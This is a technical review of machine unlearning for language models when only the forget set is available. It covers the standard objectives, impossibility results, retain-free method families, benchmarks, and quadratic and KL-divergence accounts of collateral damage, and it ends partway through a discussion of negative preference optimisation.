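# Preserving general capability when removing knowledge from a language model without retain data

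## Unlearning with only the data to be forgotten

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) of its training text well. The same weights store one person's address, a chapter of a novel and the rules of English grammar, so an engineer can't remove one of these by deleting a file. Training a new model without the unwanted text would avoid this problem, but a full training run costs too much to repeat for every request.

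The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a database record doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. Publishers object to models that reproduce copyrighted text, and developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable data points. A dangerous capability is harder to specify, and a model may rebuild it from the harmless knowledge that remains.

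### The usual objective and its missing half

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out the standard formulation. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose content the model should no longer know or reproduce. The retain set $D_r$ holds what the model should keep, which in the classical case means everything else in $D$. The ideal outcome is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from $D_r$ alone. Because training involves chance (random starting weights, the order of the examples), unlearning is exact when the unlearned weights and the retrained weights have the same probability distribution, a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite list of test questions.

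*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) separates two goals. If the developer knows which documents the model learned the unwanted facts from, unlearning can aim to approximate retraining without them. For large models, that ideal is often hard to define because nobody can list the documents behind a capability. The aim then becomes output suppression, which means lowering the probability of the outputs in the forget set while changing the model's behaviour elsewhere as little as possible. In that case the retain set is a sample of behaviour worth keeping, and it does not have to be the rest of the training data.

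For either goal, most methods that train the model further minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta), \qquad L_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights. The forgetting loss $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, $L_r$ is the average error $\ell$ on retain examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much $L_r$ counts relative to $L_f$. Some methods add a penalty $\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0)$ on the distance between the new weights and the original weights $\theta_0$.

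Without $D_r$, a method cannot compute $L_r$. Xu and colleagues note that it must either find a proxy for the retain set or omit the term. Omitting it leaves the forgetting loss and perhaps the distance penalty, neither of which contains any information about which abilities matter. With $\lambda = 0$ and the negated training loss as the forgetting loss, the objective becomes gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method and one prone to wrecking the whole model.

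Without retain data, the developer also has no direct way to measure retained loss, the model's average error on everything it should keep. Retained loss is the natural guide for choosing $\lambda$, the learning rate and when to stop, so the developer has to make those choices with incomplete information.

*FIT to Forget* (2026) reports results for Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, after 300 successive deletion requests. With gradient ascent alone, the model scored 27.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing yields 25%, and zero on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Adding a retain term reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it, with scores of 41.0% and 20.0% against 47.3% and 27.3% for the reference model. Gradient ascent is the crudest forgetting loss and 300 requests make a long sequence, so the retain term probably made more difference here than it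 would with a better method or fewer requests.

### Why there may be no retain set

The simplest case of missing retain data is a model whose developer published the weights but kept the training corpus private, so an organisation adapting the model has nothing to sample from. *GUARD* (2025) describes this case and another in which the owner deleted the data to comply with the law. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) adds the cost of storage as a reason. A licence to use some text may also have lapsed since the original training run.

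In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) study models that handle both images and text and have learned facts about particular people. Privacy deletion requests reach the developer after deployment, when a broad and representative retain corpus is hardest to obtain. Rebuilding one from the training data would mean gathering other people's personal records again, which is the kind of exposure the request was meant to end.

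Size is one obstacle to assembling a substitute for missing retain data. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 3,800 retain examples for TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about invented authors. A method that uses this retain set therefore trains on nearly everything it is supposed to preserve, which does not happen in any real deployment.

Getting retain data that is similar enough to the forgotten data is a worse obstacle. In experiments on removing science questions, *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) replaced growing shares of the science retain data, from 20% up to all of it, with equal numbers of commonsense questions. It concluded that existing methods need enough retain data from the distributions most susceptible to the unlearning, and that such data are difficult to collect, for instance when the target is a rare implanted behaviour or a user's private information. Also,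 because $L_r$ is an average, a retain set in the wrong proportions protects the wrong things, and an outsider seldom knows what proportions the original developer used.

### Four meanings of "retain-free"

Authors describe methods as retain-free, forget-only or source-free in at least four different situations, and results from one do not transfer automatically to another.

In the strictest setting, the unlearner has only the trained model and the forget set. It has no access to the rest of the training data, or to training logs, earlier checkpoints, gradients or saved statistics. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that no method can always match retraining under these terms. In their basic example, a learner receives labelled points on a line and returns the leftmost positive one as its threshold. If one dataset has positive points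 at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9, both produce the threshold 3. Retraining without the point at 3 changes the thresholds to 5 and 9. But an unlearner that has only the threshold 3 and the request "delete 3" receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer (or the same spread of random answers), which cannot be close to both targets.

An unlearner could trivially satisfy a closeness requirement by returning the same output for every input, so Radić and colleagues also require that an empty deletion request leave the model nearly unchanged. Under this condition, they show that no finite bound on the mismatch holds across all datasets and requests for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier. They also calculate how much information a model would have to store to avoid this problem. For $n$ points drawn from a domain of size $N$, the ordinary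 threshold learner stores about $\log(N/n)$ bits about its data, while supporting deletions of up to $m$ points, where $n \geq 2m$, takes on the order of $m\log(N/n)$ bits.

These are worst-case results about simple learners, and they concern how closely unlearning can match retraining. They leave open whether a language model, which memorises much of its training text, can suppress some outputs and keep its abilities. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *SHRED* using only the forget set. Within each text to be forgotten, their method lowers the probability of the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, which tend to be names, dates and other specifics. At the remaining positions, it trains the model to keep its original predictions, so the ordinary language in the forget set serves as a retain set.

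A second group of methods trains on text that the model itself generates. Ko and colleagues ask the original model about details in a person's photograph that are unrelated to identity, such as clothing or background, and then train the unlearned model to keep giving the same answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version outside unlearning, in which a frozen copy of the original model writes whole sequences for later training. Sampling adds no information that the weights lacked, so the impossibility proof still applies, but it helps in practice by turning what is already in the weights into examples that a training procedure can use.

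Text from a different model brings in outside knowledge. *GUARD* tests a substitute retain set written by GPT-4, but only for the step that scores the forget examples by their influence on retained data. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as "requiring only forget data and generated normal data". GPT-4o-mini wrote the normal data in two of the three experiments. In the TOFU experiment, most of the normal data came from the benchmark's own retain set, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

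In a further sense of "without retain data", a method may still use generic public text. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the training data with a surrogate dataset from a different distribution and adds random noise, the amount of which depends on the statistical distance between the two. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines text close to the forget set with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calls the result an approximate retain set. This assumption is the easiest to meet because anyone can download Wikipedia. However, the science-question experiments suggest that general text may not be enough, because it is far from the material that unlearning is most likely to damage.

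Finally, a method can use statistics saved before the retain data became unavailable. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, compute the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, over all the people in the training data and store it once at the end of fine-tuning. When a deletion request arrives, they subtract the contribution of the people to be forgotten and use the remainder to restrain the update. The update needs no retain images, but computing the Fisher information does, so someone who downloads a model without the stored file cannot use the method. The same five researchers wrote *Where Identity Lives*, and they use "retain-free" in both papers. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, try to do without saved statistics by estimating the curvature of the loss on the unseen data,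 which is how fast that loss rises as the weights move away from the original model.

### What continual learning offers

Researchers had met the problem of missing old data long before language models. In the 1980s McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network trained on one task and then on another tends to lose the first, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, define its size over a sequence of $T$ tasks as

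$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L(\theta_T, X_t) - L(\theta_t, X_t)\big)$$

where $L(\theta_t, X_t)$ is the loss on the test data of task $t$ just after the model has learned that task, and $L(\theta_T, X_t)$ is the loss on the same data at the end of the whole sequence. A positive $F$ means that the model has got worse at its earlier tasks.

Continual learning is the study of how to keep $F$ small. Researchers in this field usually assume that data from earlier tasks is no longer available, because of storage limits or privacy, so their methods are an obvious place to look for forget-only unlearning. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes the main families of these methods.

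Regularisation methods add a penalty $\alpha\,D(\theta, \theta^{k-1})$ to the new task's loss, where $D$ measures the distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the weights $\theta^{k-1}$ from before the task. The assumption is that the earlier weights hold everything worth keeping from the earlier data. The simplest version, anchoring, penalises movement equally for all weights, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises it more for weights that seem to matter more.

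Replay methods store a small set of old examples, sometimes with the model's old outputs, and mix them into the new training data. Liu and colleagues describe replay as the more effective approach in practice. If no old examples are available, a generative model can produce imitations, and synthetic replay in unlearning grew out of this technique.

Other methods restrict which weights may change. Some freeze the existing network and add new parts for each task. Others update only selected weights. For example, Ko and colleagues confine unlearning to the early and middle layers where they located facts about identity in their tests.

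All of these methods come from continual learning, where a model learns something new while keeping everything it already knows. Holding the old weights in place suits that goal, and the only drawback is slower learning of the new task. Unlearning, however, has to remove part of the old knowledge. A penalty on changing the weights protects the target knowledge along with everything else, and text sampled from the original model may contain the content that the developer wants gone. Similarly, freezing the weights that matter most to old knowledge may freeze the ones that unlearning has to change.

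Barez and colleagues argue that the side effects of a removal are difficult to predict because knowledge inside a model is entangled. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically for a continual learner that must also honour deletion requests. The learner's total error splits into one part from continual learning and one from unlearning, and the amount of regularisation that suits continual learning may not minimise the unlearning error. The analysis covers only a simple squared-distance penalty and leaves EWC for future work. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise calls continual learning and unlearning fundamentally different problems, but it uses distance penalties from continual learning as baselines.

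An unlearner also cannot rely on catastrophic forgetting to remove the knowledge. Liu and colleagues observe that a user may want it removed immediately, and may want the removal to leave no trace. A model that is conspicuously bad at the deleted task reveals the deletion, because a model that had never seen the task might have done tolerably well using skills from related tasks.

### The benchmarks

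Forget-only methods mostly compete on benchmarks that do supply retain data, which the experimenters withhold from training. They do not always withhold them from tuning. Hu and colleagues compare methods at the best points of their training runs, and on TOFU the utility score behind that choice includes questions from the retain set. Five test beds recur in this literature:

- TOFU consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors; experimenters fine-tune a model on all of them, try to remove some, and compare the result with a model that never saw those.
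- MUSE covers news articles and books, with tests for verbatim recall, for knowledge of the content and for signs that a text was in the training data.
- RWKU concerns real-world entities that the model learned about in ordinary training, so it has no retrained model for comparison.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity through multiple-choice questions that stand in for the dangerous material itself.
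- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, which experimenters run after unlearning to check that broad knowledge has survived.

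## Why removing one thing damages another

An unlearning method changes the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set, but the knowledge worth keeping depends on the same weights. In the standard account, which comes from continual learning, the original weights are near a minimum of the loss on the knowledge to be kept. Collateral damage is the increase in that loss as unlearning moves the weights away from where they started.

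### The retained loss near the original weights

Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights. For small changes, a Taylor expansion approximates the retained loss by

$$L_r(\theta_0+\delta) \approx L_r(\theta_0) + g_r^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_r\,\delta$$

The gradient $g_r$ contains the slope of the retained loss with respect to each weight at the starting point, so $g_r^\top\delta$ is the change in loss that the slope alone would produce. The Hessian matrix $H_r$ describes how the slope changes as the weights move. The curvature term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_r\delta$ is large when the retained loss curves sharply upward in the direction of $\delta$ and small when it curves only slightly.

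The gradient term should be small for a fully trained model. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the forget and retain gradients cancel when weighted by their number of examples, so the retain gradient is close to zero if the forget set is small. EWC therefore drops the gradient term and uses Fisher information to estimate the curvature. But developers usually stop training a large language model well short of a minimum, so some of the gradient term remains.

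A single step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\delta = \eta g_f$, where $g_f$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\, g_r\cdot g_f + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_f^\top H_r\, g_f$$

Damage should therefore grow with the distance the weights move. Where the gradient term is negligible, doubling the distance in a fixed direction should quadruple the damage. For a given distance, damage should be proportional to the curvature along the path. Damage should also grow with the overlap between the two gradients, $g_r\cdot g_f$, which is large and positive when the weight changes that raise the forget loss also raise the retained loss.

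A model that starts with no overlap can acquire it during unlearning, because a move of $\delta$ changes the retain gradient to roughly $g_r + H_r\delta$. The change is large when $\delta$ lies in a direction of high curvature. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) analyses an update that removes the component of the forget gradient along the retain gradient. This eliminates the linear term in the change in retain loss but leaves the curvature term, so the protection is good only for small steps. The update also needs the retain gradient, which a forget-only method doesn't have.

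### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its retained loss is $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$, and forgetting is complete when $a+b=1$. The curvature is 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$.

| End point $(a, b)$ | Distance moved | Retained loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.625 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

The model has forgotten the target equally well at all three points, but the damage differs by a factor of a hundred. The lowest loss on the line $a+b=1$ is 0.495, at $(1/101, 100/101)$, so putting all the change into $b$ is almost optimal.

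The shortest route to the line $a+b=1$ ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the damage is 25 times as great as at (0, 1). Distance therefore predicts damage only when the direction is fixed. Gradient ascent takes this route if the forgetting loss depends only on $a+b$, because it then pushes both weights equally. Along the route, the dot product of the push (1, 1) and the retain gradient $(100a, b)$ rises from zero to 50.5. An unlearning method that uses only forget data can measure $a+b$, but it has no direct way to tell that moving $a$ away from zero does 100 times as much damage as moving $b$ by the same amount.

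### Evidence on overlap and curvature

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out how much overlap must cost. They consider one small step, of length at most $R$, that has to raise the forget loss by at least $Q$, and they ask how low the change in retained loss can go. Using only the gradient terms, and unless the two gradients oppose each other strongly, the answer is

$$\frac{\kappa\, Q}{\|g_f\|^2} \;-\; \|g_{r\perp}\|\sqrt{R^2-\frac{Q^2}{\|g_f\|^2}}, \qquad \kappa = g_r\cdot g_f$$

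Here $g_{r\perp}$ is the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. The term with $\kappa$ is the damage from moving straight along the forget gradient until the forget loss has risen by $Q$. The term after the minus sign is how much the method can reduce that damage by using the rest of its step to improve performance on the retained data without undoing the forgetting. Plain gradient ascent gets none of this reduction because a forget-only method can't compute $g_{r\perp}$. If $\kappa$ is high enough, no small step can achieve the required forgetting without some damage, even with perfect knowledge of the retained data.

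To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They made forget sets that ranged from a single class to a random mixture resembling the retained data. The more similar the forget set was to the retained data, the higher the estimated $\kappa$ (with a correlation of at least 0.986) and the harder unlearning was, both for their own algorithm and for the others they tried. $\kappa$ also rose as unlearning went on, as it does in the two-weight model. In Llama-2-7B-chat, $\kappa$ averaged $6.1\times10^{-4}$ when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten text and $4.0\times10^{-4}$ when it did not.

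*Confess What You Know* (2026) tracks the overlap between the forget and retain gradients while a language model unlearns by gradient ascent. The forget set mixed facts the model had memorised with facts it was never trained on, and the paper measures how much each group contributed to the gradient term. The untrained facts caused most of the damage. Their gradients overlapped broadly with the retain gradient, while the gradients of memorised facts, which concern particular entities, overlapped little. Trying to unlearn a fact the model was never trained on therefore damages its general capability without removing any knowledge, which matters for an outsider who may not know exactly what the model memorised.

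These results are correlations between overlap and damage. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports another in image networks before and after grokking, a late stage of training when a network that had only fitted its training data starts to generalise. Before grokking, the cosine similarity between forget and retain gradients was 0.990 in one network and 0.999 in another, so almost any update against the forget set also damaged performance on the retained data. After grokking, the gradients were much closer to perpendicular and unlearning did less damage. But grokked networks also differ in many other ways, any of which might also reduce the damage.

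Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports on six language models, each with 254 million weights and trained on English Wikipedia. The training procedure separated biology from other subjects to a different degree in each model. Three unlearning methods then removed biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less on everything else under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. The text and the unlearning algorithms were the same, so the difference must come from how the models stored their knowledge. The models are small, however, and the modest effect under the third method suggests that much of the damage it does has another cause.

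The evidence on curvature comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *MixSD* (2026) examines language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights that learned new facts. It divides the average curvature along the training path by the curvature expected in a random direction, using Fisher information in place of the Hessian. This ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 in the three sizes, and predicted it much better than the squared distance moved, so the direction of the update matters. But the ratio explains only about a third of the variation in forgetting in the smallest and largest models, and two thirds in the middle one.

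Other things being equal, a model should still forget more the further training moves it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a controlled study of training one model to imitate another, found that forgetting depended largely on the learning rate. In one setting, a lower rate removed most of the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task about the same. This fits the prediction, since a lower rate usually moves the model less.

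### Damage concentrates near the target

An average over the retain set doesn't show which examples were damaged. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare an unlearned model with a retrained one example by example. They find that the damage concentrates on examples whose internal representations are close to those of the forget set, a pattern they call localised collateral forgetting.

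They start with linear regression, where the model predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ as $x^\top\theta$. The developer wants to delete one point, $(x_f, y_f)$, and runs $T$ steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. Each step multiplies the error on that point by $m = 1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, because the gradient is proportional to the error and ascent makes the error bigger. All the movement in the weights lies along $x_f$, so it reaches a retained point $x_q$ only through the dot product of the two. On average, the squared error at $x_q$ exceeds that of the retrained model by

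$$\sigma^2\,(m^T-1)^2\left(\frac{x_q^\top x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\right)^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of training points grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data.

Suppose both feature vectors have length 1 and $2\eta = 0.1$. After ten steps, a retained point with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one has an excess error of about $2.1\sigma^2$, compared with $0.23\sigma^2$ for a point with a similarity of 0.3. After fifty steps, the less similar point's excess error is about $1{,}200\sigma^2$. Stopping late therefore adds much more error than having close neighbours.

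Squared error in a linear model is quadratic, so the second-order expansion is exact. The gradient term nearly averages out, because the original model's errors on two different points are almost uncorrelated. That leaves the curvature term. The curvature of the loss at $x_q$ in the direction $x_f$ is proportional to $(x_q^\top x_f)^2$, so in this model, similarity to the deleted point determines the curvature along the path.

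The logistic case concerns a classifier with two classes and a different forgetting method, which gives the forget examples fresh coin-flip labels at every step and trains on those. Dolgova and Stich assume that the model has at least as many weights as training examples and fits them all exactly. If the method doesn't also shrink the weights towards zero, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' scores on a retained example $x_q$ is

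$$\alpha_q^\top\big(z_T^{(F)} - z_0^{(F)}\big)$$

The vector $z^{(F)}$ holds the scores on the forget examples, at the start and at the end. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe how much of $x_q$ is a combination of forget examples. A retained example that shares no features with the forget set keeps its exact score, while the score of one that shares many features changes almost as much as those of the forget examples. With some shrinkage and enough steps, the classifier's predictions approach even odds for every input, which is far from what retraining would give.

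Training on all the retained data alongside the random labels restores the correct scores on that data, but the model can still get new examples wrong if they share features with the forget set. Dolgova and Stich attribute this to the random labels, which teach the model something other than the sensible guesses a retrained model would have made about the deleted examples.

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes. They removed half of the training images of couches from a classifier. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

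| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points overall and by 33.1 points on the retained couches. It harmed these slightly more than the deleted couches, so it did not distinguish between the two. Influence unlearning, which approximates retraining using an estimate of curvature, looks nearly perfect on overall accuracy but lost 25 points on the retained couches. These couches make up about half a percent of the retained images, so even a 33-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

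The proposed remedy is a local teacher, a small network trained on the thousand retained images most similar to the deleted ones. Its predictions for the deleted images replace the random labels. The method needs retain data both to train the teacher and to do the unlearning, so it can't be used as it stands when only the forget data is available.

Dolgova and Stich experimented only on image classifiers, but *PreUnlearn* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models. It sorts test text into three groups by distance from the forget set and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting each. The damage decreased with distance for every combination of model and algorithm, and it was greatest with gradient ascent. Across 100 forget sets, the damage that gradient ascent did to Llama-3.1-8B varied by a factor of about two.

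### A rival account: divergence on the new task

The quadratic account measures how far the weights move and in which direction. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends instead on how far the model's predictions move, and that it is enough to measure this on the new task. Their predictor is the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\Big]$$

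where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the fine-tuned one and $\tau$ the new task. Nothing in the formula requires old data. If it also held for unlearning, a developer could estimate the damage from the forget set alone.

The idea came from comparing two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up objects. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their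 earlier abilities.

To look for the cause, they needed many short training runs, so they built a small version of the experiment. They trained a three-layer network on two image tasks together, deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and recognising items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of predictions were equally correct, and some were much closer to the original model's than others.

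In this small image network, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), regardless of the training method. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship for noisy benchmark scores.

Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the toy network. The total change in the weights had an $R^2$ of 0.34, and the change weighted by Fisher information on the old task had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels for the digits lay closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the choice of target predictions affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

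For small moves the two accounts are closer than they look. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) includes a derivation of the standard result that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta + O(\|\delta\|^3)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information on the inputs $\mathcal{D}$. If the model's probabilities match the retained data well, $F$ on that data is close to the Hessian $H_r$, so the curvature term is approximately the KL divergence on the retained data. The rival account uses the divergence on the new task instead. This works as a proxy when the weight changes that alter predictions on the new task also alter them on the old ones.

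On this reasoning, the Fisher-weighted distance on the old task should have been the best predictor in the toy experiment, but it wasn't. The networks may have moved too far for a local approximation to hold, or the Fisher estimate may have left out interactions between weights. *In-Cell Learning* lends some support to the second explanation, since damage there kept growing with the square of the distance even where an estimate that treats each weight separately failed.

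### Does the KL law hold elsewhere?

Later tests of the law in language models have given mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught two models of 7 and 8 billion weights new material with several fine-tuning methods. They correlated the KL divergence on the training text with losses in instruction-following and mathematics. For synthetic news articles, the correlations ran from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the law.

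*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights. Forgetting increased with divergence under evolution strategies but not under reinforcement learning, where old skills held steady over a wide range of divergence. The weights also moved several orders of magnitude further under evolution strategies, so that distance is at least as good an explanation of the contrast as divergence.

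Researchers also disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues that the reason is training on the model's own outputs. It also finds that supervised training on outputs that approximate the model's own can reduce forgetting substantially. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* finds no consistent advantage to using a model's own outputs when the objective and learning rate are the same.

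None of these experiments involved unlearning. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest, and proves that the change in usefulness on retained prompts is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}}$. This KL divergence is measured on the retained prompts, so a method that has only the forget set can't compute it. The bound is also only an upper limit, and gives little evidence about whether methods with more divergence on the forget set do more damage.

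There is good reason to doubt that the law would carry over unchanged. Divergence on the new task is a by-product of learning in ordinary fine-tuning, but the forgetting loss in unlearning is designed to produce it, so a high value may simply mean that the unlearning worked. Suppose the original model gives the unwanted answer with probability 0.9 and the developer wants to reduce this to 0.01. Any model that meets this target has a divergence of at least 3.8 on that prompt, in natural-log units, even if it preserves the relative probabilities of all the other answers.

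The idea could still hold for divergence above this minimum. It would then predict that, at equal forgetting, the method with the least surplus divergence on the forget set does the least damage. Researchers could easily test this on existing benchmarks, but the two-weight model shows how it might fail. If the model's predictions on the forget set depend only on $a+b$, then both the predictions and the divergence are identical at all three end points, even though the damage ranges from 0.5 to 50.

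### Where the quadratic account fails

The expansion approximates the retained loss near the original weights, and its error grows with the cube of the distance from them. Chen and colleagues calculate that ignoring curvature in a single training step causes a relative error of at most $\tfrac12\eta\lambda_{\max}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. For a typical image classifier at their learning rate, this is under 1%. The approximation was less accurate in their language-model experiment, where a version of the algorithm designed to reduce the retained loss slightly increased it until they lowered the learning rate. Their method recalculates the gradients at every step, whereas a penalty that uses only the curvature at the starting point has to stay accurate over the full change in the weights.

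Severe damage doesn't look quadratic either. In *FIT to Forget*, gradient ascent left Llama-2-7B-chat barely above chance on MMLU. Moving the weights further could hardly lower that score, so a quadratic curve would predict losses in accuracy that can't happen.

Unbounded forgetting losses make large weight changes hard to avoid. Gradient ascent maximises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted text, and this has no maximum. In normal training the gradient shrinks as the model succeeds, but in ascent the gradient on the unwanted token's output score grows towards a fixed size as $p$ falls. A small learning rate only delays the weights' departure from the region where the expansion is accurate. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) instead trains the model towards a substitute answer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and,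 unlike KL divergence, has an upper limit.

Shared representations cause a different problem: even an accurate formula may not reveal a way to remove the target without damaging retained knowledge. Suppose the retained loss in the two-weight model is $50(a+b)^2$, so that the retained knowledge depends on the same combination of weights as the target. Every point on the line $a+b=1$ then has a retained loss of 50. The only flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, which forgets nothing, so even a perfect estimate of the curvature would not prevent the damage.

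In a real model, such knowledge may account for only a small part of the retained loss. $H_r$ averages curvature over all the retained data, and because so few of the images are couches, it can be nearly flat in a direction that ruins the model's performance on the remaining couches. A method that follows the average curvature may then change the weights in that direction.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, proves a version of this that depends on when the model learned the target facts. If the facts were added by fine-tuning, they can be removed without damage, because the weights from before fine-tuning lack them and retain all the original model's abilities. For facts from the original training, the paper derives a lower bound on the damage that is greater than zero, under assumptions about the model's behaviour near its starting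 weights. TOFU's facts about invented authors are added by fine-tuning, while a deployed model's hazardous knowledge usually comes from its original training.

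## Choosing a forgetting loss that needs no retain data

Without a retain term, the forgetting loss alone determines how far and in which direction the weights move. So it matters whether the loss has an end point and what the model predicts at that point.

### Gradient ascent and its slower relative

Gradient ascent lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the log-probability of the forgotten answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, without limit, and its steps don't shrink as forgetting proceeds. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the TOFU authors in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the model's utility quickly fell to zero. Its similarity to a model retrained without those authors rose briefly and then fell, because the unlearned model began to write gibberish.

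Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the original model. Zhang and colleagues treat the forgotten text as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. Dropping the missing half leaves

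$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big], \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The last factor is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, so NPO is gradient ascent with a multiplier. At the start of training, $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. If training then cuts the probability of every token in a 20-token answer tenfold, $r$ falls to $10^{-20}$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier falls to about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 throughout training and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

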